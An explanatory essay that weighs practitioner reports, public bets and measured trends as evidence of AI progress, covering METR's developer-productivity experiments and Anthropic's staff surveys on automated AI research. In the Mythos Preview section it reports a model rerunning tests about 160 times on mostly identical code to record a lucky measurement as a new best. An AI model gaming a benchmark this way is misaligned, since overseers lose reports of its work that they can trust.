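# Practitioner anecdotes, public expert bets and trend data as evidence about AI progress

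## Three kinds of evidence about AI progress

People judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving from three main kinds of evidence. Users and developers describe what AI systems did for them. Well-known experts make predictions, and a few bet money on them. Researchers score successive systems on the same tasks and plot the results over time. The three kinds of evidence often seem to conflict, partly because they bear on different questions.

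Suppose a reader learns that a model did an engineer's week of work in an hour, that a professor has bet that AI will fail at some task before 2030, and that a chart shows test scores rising steeply. How much each piece of news should change the reader's beliefs depends on which claim about AI the reader has in mind, and on how likely the same news would have been if that claim were false.

### Reports, demonstrations, bets and trends

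A practitioner report is an account of what AI did for someone who uses or builds it, without a controlled comparison. In a well-known example from early January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on X that her colleagues had been trying since the previous year to build software for coordinating several AI agents. She described the problem to Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, and it "generated what we built last year in an hour".

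Dogan herself said that the result was not perfect and that her prompt was only three paragraphs long. She added that she was building "a toy version on top of some of the existing ideas" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team...* (2026), Google had explored several approaches without reaching consensus, and Dogan later explained that it had become trivial to take one's knowledge and build the thing again. The two timescales therefore cover different work, since the year included working out and debating what to build, while the hour went on a small version of something she already understood. Her report still has some value as evidence because she knew the field well enough to judge the output, and she advised sceptics to run their own test in a field where they could do the same.

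A demonstration is a single result, such as a solved problem or a working program, that someone shows as evidence of what AI can do. Outsiders can inspect it, which they cannot do with a report. If Dogan had published the code, her report would have become a demonstration. A public bet is a publicly announced wager with stakes, a deadline and written settlement terms that state what counts as winning and who will judge.

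Systematic measurement mostly uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A benchmark stays useful until saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that they no longer distinguish one system from another. Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing the measured rate of change. If the best score went from 20 percent to 40 percent last year, the simplest extrapolation gives 60 percent next year. Three years after that, it gives an impossible 120 percent, so the forecaster also has to consider the scale's upper limit.

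### Four claims that people confuse

Arguments about AI progress often go wrong because one side is defending one of these claims while the other attacks a different one:

- AI can do X at least once. One genuine success establishes this, and no number of failures refutes it, since a better prompt or a newer model may succeed.
- AI does X reliably. Here the number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries and a model that succeeds 19 times in 20 can both produce the same impressive screenshot.
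- AI is improving at a given rate. This takes at least two dated measurements on the same scale, and preferably many more.
- AI is changing work or the economy. The relevant evidence is about finished projects, output, wages and hiring. A team that cannot agree on a design will not finish a year's project in an hour because the coding got faster.

Dogan's post is good evidence that a coding tool could, at least once, build a toy version of a fairly complex system from a short description. It is much weaker evidence about how often that happens, and it doesn't measure a success rate or Google's output. Sceptics also read too much into single examples when they pass around a chatbot's silly error. The error shows that the system is not perfectly reliable, but not that it lacks the ability, and even less that progress has stopped.

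### How far evidence should move a belief

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1:4, to the claim that AI tools now reliably finish in hours programming jobs that used to take a team months. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reader then sees an enthusiastic post by an engineer. The chance of seeing such a post is perhaps 90 percent if the claim is true, but it may still be 60 percent if the claim is false, because so many engineers are trying these tools that some are bound to get unusually good results. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds move from 1:4 to 1.5:4 and the probability rises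 from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

Now suppose engineers had picked 50 such jobs in advance and the tool had finished most of them. That result might have an 80 percent chance if the claim is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false, a ratio of 8. The same reader would go from 20 percent to 67 percent confidence in the claim.

The post is weak evidence here because of a selection effect, meaning that the cases people see differ systematically from the cases they don't. People rarely post about the hour when the tool produced nothing usable. Further posts add less evidence if they all echo the same product launch, and readers tend to give vivid stories too much weight. Selection hardly matters, though, for the claim that AI can do something at least once. If that claim were false, there would be no success to select, so a demonstration is close to conclusive once someone has verified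 that it is genuine.

### What the terms of a bet reveal

A bet puts a bound on what the bettor believes. Suppose someone risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and thinks the chance of winning is *p*. The expected gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*. Setting this to zero gives *p*(*a* + *b*) = *a*, so the break-even probability is

*p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Someone who bets purely for the money should accept only if they think their chance of winning is high enough to at least break even on average. A person who risks $100 to win $400 needs a 20 percent chance, so they might take the bet even if they think they will probably lose. A person who risks $400 to win $100 needs an 80 percent chance. News stories tend to leave out the odds and report that an expert "bet on" an outcome as if the expert had called it likely.

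Even then, a bet reveals only the minimum probability the bettor assigns to an outcome. Someone who bets at even odds may think the outcome is 51 percent likely or 99 percent likely. The economist Alex Tabarrok made a related point in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), written after the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a bet to one of his critics and the public editor of *The New York Times* objected. Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds implied by his own model, then between 3 and 4 to 1 for Barack Obama, and a coin toss could have decided which. A forecaster who will take either side at the same odds reveals the probability he assigns to the outcome.

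Forecasters who state probabilities need a different kind of scoring. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the usual method. In its common form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. They are well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities.

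### The case for betting, and its limits

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson argued for using bets in science, complaining that academics win rewards mainly "for telling a good story, rather than for being right". His example was Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries dismissed his theory of continental drift as impossible. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect putting at least a 20 percent chance on his vindication. His opponents would then have had to accept that estimate or bet against it, instead of relying on ridicule alone.

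Hanson wanted to go beyond private wagers to a market, which he called "idea futures". A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if a claim is true and the other pays $10 if it is false, so the bank takes no risk. People then trade the coupons separately. If the "true" coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32 percent chance that the claim is true. Unlike a bet between two people, the price pools many people's views and moves when news arrives.

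Tabarrok argues that a willingness to bet signals honest belief, because betting costs more for people who talk nonsense than for people who don't. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), he added that betting, as a tax on nonsense, also reduces the supply of it, because people who have to agree on terms become more careful and precise. This second benefit may well be the larger one. To bet on whether AI will "understand" a film, the two parties must first write down what would count as understanding, and many disagreements shrink when they do.

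Tyler Cowen, who writes the same blog, disagreed. He compared small personal bets to sports loyalties, because the reward is pride, including pride in betting at all, and said they don't reveal beliefs especially well. He thought that how people spend their money and time is better evidence. Tabarrok replied that most beliefs about the future have no matching investment, and that even small bets do in practice change what people say. Both can be right, since a $100 bet can force a professor to be precise but still be far too small to make the professor honest about a probability, especially if the publicity is worth more than the stake.

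People may also bet for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The economist Noah Smith once made bets with two people, arranged so that he could not lose, and each of them thought him an idiot for offering. A translator who fears for her job could sensibly bet, as insurance, that AI will soon match human translators, even if she thinks it unlikely. And some beliefs are nearly impossible to bet on. Hanson noted that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it, because by the time they won, they would no longer care about the winnings.

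Bets are also a distorted measure of expert opinion because people choose whom they bet against. Hanson advised declining when a stranger proposes a bet on an odd subject, because the offer itself suggests that the wording hides a trick. Famous bettors can wait for whichever challenger offers the best terms, so the odds they get reflect the most confident person who came forward and may be far from the average expert opinion.

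Finally, a single yes-or-no result carries little information. Suppose one expert gave an event 60 percent, another gave it 40 percent, and they bet at even money. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the winner's estimate is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, the same as for the engineer's post above. A long record is much stronger evidence, provided the bets are reasonably independent. Hanson's example was Piers Corbyn, who made about 25 bets a month on the British weather for six months and won 80 percent of them. The odds against doing that by luck ranged from 200 to 1 to 10<sup>20</sup> to 1, depending on how independent one assumed the bets were.

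### David Levy's chess bet

One of the oldest public bets on AI began in August 1968, when David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Optimism in the field had already led to one failed prediction, made in 1958, that machines would defeat all humans at chess within ten years (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990, *ComputerChess History*).

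The stake was substantial for Levy, who recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year and was "absolutely certain" of winning. Over the next few years he brought in two more opponents at £250 each, both of whom had told him they thought he would lose. One was Seymour Papert of MIT, who had wanted to give the machines only five years. Michie then doubled his own share, which took the total to £1,250. At even money, the bets committed Levy to a probability of at least 50 percent that he would win, and his opponents to at least 50 percent that he would lose.

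In 1978, in Toronto, Levy beat Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the day, by 3½ points to 1½. He lost one game, after choosing an unsound opening to see what would happen. Nobody had written down the terms of the bet, so an opponent could have argued that this one loss counted as a program beating him. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid with good grace, but by Levy's account the fourth man never did. McCarthy wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had been expecting an intelligent program, and the real progress had come from "brute force" programs that examined enormous numbers of positions. If a brute force program had beaten Levy before the deadline, McCarthy would have won the bet despite being wrong about what kind of program would do it.

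Levy won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz. By 1984 he could see the machines catching up and stopped betting, though he left a prize open for the first program to beat him in a match. Deep Thought beat him 4-0 in London in December 1989, the score he had predicted. He also said that the publicity from the bet had been very good for his career, the motive Cowen would have looked for.

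Levy, the sceptic, won the bet, but it was a poor guide to the pace of progress. In 1973, with five years left, he wrote that he would win even if the period were extended by ten years, and he was right by little more than a year. He also speculated then that no program would become an International Master (his own title) before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Thought was already far stronger than Levy in 1989, and in 1997 its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

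## Programmers' reports of working faster, checked against the clock

Dogan could only compare her hour with Claude Code to a year of rather different work. To find out whether AI makes programmers faster, researchers have to time similar jobs with and without it. They also have to choose at random which jobs get AI, because programmers would otherwise use it for the jobs it does best. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran such an experiment on the AI tools of February to June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

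### The early-2025 experiment

The 16 participants were experienced developers of large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Choosing the tasks in advance matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one change into several, which would raise counts of lines or changes even if nobody got more done.

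The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average job took two hours. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models. METR paid them $150 an hour and gave them basic training in Cursor. The developers logged their own working time on each job, including fixes after code review, and usually recorded their screens so that METR could check how they had worked.

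The researchers then estimated the percentage change in completion time,

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They adjusted for how hard each job was, using the developers' own advance predictions. The adjustment made the result less dramatic, because the coin had happened to assign AI to slightly harder jobs, and a plain comparison of averages would have put the change at +34 percent.

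After the adjustment, jobs took 19 percent longer with AI allowed. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. By that estimate, a job that would have taken an hour without AI took 48 minutes with it, but it actually took about 71. METR also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered to pay them for accuracy. Their predictions were further off than the developers', with the economists expecting savings of 39 percent and the machine learning specialists 38 percent.

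### Why the developers misjudged

The developers made this error even though the times came from their own logs. They were also fairly good at telling a long job from a short one, and their predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without. But nobody did the same job twice, so each developer had to guess how long a job would have taken otherwise. When jobs range from minutes to hours, a 19 percent difference is very hard to notice without adding up the logs. The developers had expected to save about a quarter of their time, which probably shaped their guesses.

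Developers may also mistake less effort for less time. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. One said working with AI "felt like less effort", although others noticed no difference. After the experiment, 69 percent kept using Cursor, which could be a sensible choice for someone who would rather work a bit longer and get less tired.

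Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, all of it tentative because the subgroups were so small. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and one wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and doing it by hand. They also knew unwritten things about their projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to support an old data format. The slowdown seemed worse on the kinds of task they knew best. Because they were free to ignore the AI whenever it got in the way, their overconfidence in it is also part of the explanation.

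The 44 percent of developers who had tried Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody showed clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. These results weaken the common objection that the developers had not learned to use the tools, but they do not rule out a benefit after several hundred hours.

The result applies to experts working on large, old codebases they know very well, with the tools of early 2025. The researchers thought that small new projects and unfamiliar code might well go faster with AI. An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues found that AI made programmers 56 percent faster at writing a basic web server. Dogan's toy version was closer to that kind of job.

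Sixteen people are also a small sample. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed that the effect of AI varies between groups of developers as much as effects vary between trials in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat with other developers could find that tasks take anywhere from 55 percent less time with AI to 193 percent more. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect of AI is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. Even at the favourable end of METR's own interval, these developers took 2 percent more time with AI, while they believed that it had saved them 20 percent.

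### The follow-up that METR did not trust

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers had switched to coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes with little supervision. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

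Both intervals include zero. METR also called the data an unreliable signal, because too many developers had come to dislike working without AI, which distorted the experiment in several ways. If the estimates were reliable, a swing from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster in under a year would be a large change.

The distortion started with recruitment, as more and more developers refused to do half their work without AI. One of the original developers felt torn about coming back, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Developers who expect the most from AI lose the most when a task is randomly assigned to be done without it. They were therefore the most likely to stay away, and the average gain among those who remained was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining.

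Of the developers who did join, between 30 and 50 percent told METR that they had held back certain jobs because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such jobs can greatly understate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours unaided, and that AI saves 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. With AI, all ten take 13.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 31 percent. If the developer submits only the first seven, METR will measure a saving of 10 percent, even if it assigns the jobs at random and times them accurately.

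Some developers also failed to finish some of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mainly abandoned tasks that were taking a long time, the measured average time without AI was too short, which made AI look less useful than it was.

Agents also made the recorded times less reliable. A developer may spend ten minutes instructing an agent, work on something unrelated for an hour while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. Logging all 80 minutes hides most of the saving, while logging 20 counts only the developer's attention and ignores any time lost switching between tasks. Several developers found it hard to say how long such a job had taken, and the error could go in either direction.

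METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It considered it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase. It based that judgement largely on conversations with the participants. METR had earlier shown that developers judge their own speed badly, but it now relied partly on their reports because its timing data were no longer reliable.

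TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for very large gains among the jobs that METR timed. The overall time saving was 6 percent. It rose to 12 percent on jobs that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and to 25 percent for the developer with the largest estimated gain. These savings are modest compared with what people were posting online, but they cannot settle whether very large gains occur, because the jobs and developers with the most to gain may be the ones missing from the data.

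The refusals show that developers valued their tools enough to give up paid work, but they don't prove a large speedup. Most of the developers in the first experiment kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down on average.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

When few people will work without AI, researchers can still ask them how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the answers in May. METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. Three other questions were about the value of their work. For example, METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The medians on these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

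A reported speedup can differ from the gain in useful output because people take on different tasks once AI makes them quick to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the work goes at its usual speed, the week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. The academic can honestly report a speedup of 3.9 times, even though the research is hardly any further along and the academic would never have built the website without AI.

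METR also followed up the largest claims, which came from seven people who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. The remaining two had said too little to judge. None of the tenfold claims clearly held up, though seven cases are few, and having already seen one productivity illusion may have made METR quick to find another.

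Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is close to what the developers in METR's first experiment believed at the time, although their logs showed a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, so their recollections may be accurate for many of them. But they may also have overestimated their gains as METR's developers did, in which case the rise from 1.3 to 2 would be better evidence of the trend than either number is of the level.

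The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leaned towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier illusion and had corrected for it, but could not rule out that they had overcorrected.

### Did practitioners notice first?

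So far, timed experiments have mostly contradicted programmers' reports of working faster. But experiments are slow, and METR's follow-up pooled tasks from several months in which the tools were changing quickly. If agents became much more useful in late 2025, people using them every day could have known well before researchers had results to publish.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, is a good test case because he started out unimpressed. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, and wrote on X that he had written almost all of it by hand. He had tried coding agents and found them unhelpful on balance. That month he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would take about a decade to get agents working properly. On January 26, 2026 he reported that his habits had changed within a few weeks, from about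 80 percent coding by hand with autocomplete and 20 percent agents in November to the reverse in December. In February he wrote that coding agents had basically started working only in December.

Simon Willison, the programmer and blogger who had quoted Dogan's post, dated the change to about the same time. In early January 2026 he wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both only weeks old, felt like an inflection point that had brought many harder coding problems within reach. Willison knew that programmers can misjudge their own speed, because he had written about METR's first experiment in July 2025.

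A reversal like Karpathy's is stronger evidence than another post from someone who praises every new model, because he had publicly dismissed agents in October and was unlikely to embrace them by January if nothing had changed. Willison's agreement adds less, since both men were trying the same new models amid the same online excitement.

Programmers copy each other's use of tools. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. The odds of trying GitHub's agent were about three times as high for engineers who saw more than a quarter of their wider team using it as for those whose colleagues did not use it at all.

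But the same study also suggests that the excitement had some basis. Engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted for the whole four months. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it adds the change to the program.) The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, and pull requests are only a proxy for useful work. The increase is also a much smaller change than the reversal in how Karpathy wrote his code.

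Figures from Anthropic show a steeper rise. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, reports that Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025 as in a baseline from before 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second. He used a standard economic formula to estimate research output from code output. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, and AI multiplies their code by *M* but helps with nothing else, their research output rises by a factor of *M*<sup>*β*</sup>. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, that is about 2.8.

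*M* is the weak point. In METR's first experiment, the ten developers who completed both kinds of job wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is padded by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, then *M* falls to 4.4 and the formula gives 2.1. Some of the extra code may also have little value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The exact multiplier matters less for the timing, though, than the jump between late 2025 and early 2026, which padding alone probably cannot explain.

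The models themselves also seem to have started improving faster at about this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared progress before and after October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), progress on well-defined tasks had become roughly twice as fast, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method. METR could not publish most of its best evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

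Karpathy and Willison were therefore probably right that something real had changed, and they said so months before the measurements appeared. Anyone who answered them in January 2026 with METR's 19 percent slowdown was citing a careful measurement of tools that were almost a year old. But neither man had measured how much faster he worked, and Karpathy said in the January post that it was unclear how to measure the speedup. He felt much faster, but thought the main effect was that he now did many things that had not been worth coding before. METR tried to capture this difference between speed and value in its survey.

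### Newer comparisons, in the second half of 2026

An experiment can compare two AI models without asking anyone to work without AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) gave all participants the same job, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. It randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

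Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and the score did not depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. But the pilot used a single task with a clear numerical target, and agents do especially well at that kind of work. The pilot also does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, which allowed a similar comparison in ordinary work. Most Fable 5 users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week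 by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). In a separate comparison across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not (interval −4.9 to +10.2). Both intervals include zero.

Willison had a similar experience in November 2025. He lost his preview access to Opus 4.5 partway through a project, went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and found that he kept working at the same pace. Both models may have been good enough for the work he was doing.

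However, Hua's title claims more than the data can support. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7 percent of their pull requests merged within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 percent were merged by the developer who opened them, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mostly means that the developer was satisfied with their own work. A better model could have let developers attempt harder changes or finish each one in half the time, and neither would show up in the merge rate.

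Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a more demanding measure of output, the number of work items that companies completed and put into use. They had data on 718 companies up to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. But the number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

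The delay was in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a similar pattern in data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, where individual gains persisted but review times and bugs per developer grew several times faster. A programmer at one of these companies could truthfully report producing a third more code while colleagues spent more time checking it.

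## Staff opinion as evidence in Anthropic's safety assessments

Anthropic relies partly on its employees' opinions to judge how dangerous its models are. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires it to assess whether a new model could automate AI research. Such a model might help build a better one, which might do the same in turn, and AI could then advance much faster than people are prepared for. No test measures this ability directly, and by early 2026 the substitute tests Anthropic had been using were no longer useful.

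### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The substitutes were research tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Failing these tasks showed that a model could not replace a researcher, but a model that passed them might still be bad at the rest of the job, such as deciding what to work on.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, had saturated or nearly saturated most tasks in one set. It scored 0.613 on another set of scaled-down research projects, whose designer had judged 0.6 to be the level of an entry-level researcher.

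Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. It asked whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. According to the Risk Report, none of the 16 thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

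### What the 16 answers could show

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the survey was the main basis for Anthropic's judgement and that its result was less clear-cut than "none of the 16" suggests.

Five people had originally given a different answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. More accurately, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

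METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The procedure was still one-sided, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Anyone who had answered "unlikely" by mistake heard nothing, so the corrections could only lower the count.

The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. A 40 percent chance is far from "very low", so even a unanimous result could not have supported the company's conclusion. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

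METR also thought that the wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the threshold "out or in", and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor issues. That seems right, since Anthropic would not have learned much more from 160 people choosing between the same coarse options.

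METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so it doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical that staff who had not used a model for long could tell how much more it might do with better tools.

Even an accurate "no" to the question of whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers would not have ruled out all of the danger. AI might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic would still need its researchers, but AI could be advancing much faster.

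METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its reasons came mostly from outside the Risk Report, namely its own tests of the model and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it neither did so nor redacted anything.)

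### One in 18, and a fourfold gain

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, so nobody could check the model's abilities against months of public use. The research tasks did not help assess them either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes its abilities and safety tests, reported that the model had made one training program run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

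Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of having one after three months of work on the supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had after an earlier survey, but it did not follow up this time.

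At most five of the 18, or 28 percent, therefore thought a replacement was at least 50 percent likely. For Opus 4.6, the figure before the follow-up had been five of 16, or 31 percent. Yet Mythos Preview was a far stronger model by almost every other measure. Perhaps the staff had become stricter about what counts as a replacement, or the samples were too small to show the difference.

Anthropic gave more weight to less formal staff opinion. The official in charge of the policy had talked to employees and watched how they worked, and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, but it published some examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran tests about 160 times, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new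 best. Anthropic found these examples by searching internal complaints, so they show how the model failed but not how often.

A model would now cross the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if it sped up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. (This was a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few huge answers than an ordinary average does.) Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched the company's experience, but it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

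### From faster researchers to faster research

How much a fourfold gain would speed up AI progress depends on what "four times as productive" means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguished several meanings. The strongest is that Anthropic would do equally well if its staff stopped using AI but worked four times as fast at everything, from coding to meetings. He called this a fourfold serial labour acceleration.

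A weaker meaning is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Like the speedups in METR's survey, that number can be far larger than the gain in useful output. Another possible meaning is that having AI is like employing four times as many people, which Greenblatt thinks is worth much less than having the same people work four times as fast.

He then estimated what the strongest version would do to AI progress. If staff work *X* times as fast and have *C* times as much computing power for experiments, he thinks research speeds up by roughly

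*X*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>.

If computing power stays the same, *C* is 1, and making staff four times as fast makes research 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.14, times as fast. The gain is smaller than fourfold because experiments also need computing power. If a team can test only ten ideas a week, coming up with forty instead of ten won't make it learn four times as much.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not provide. Overall progress would then be

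(2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3 = 1.76

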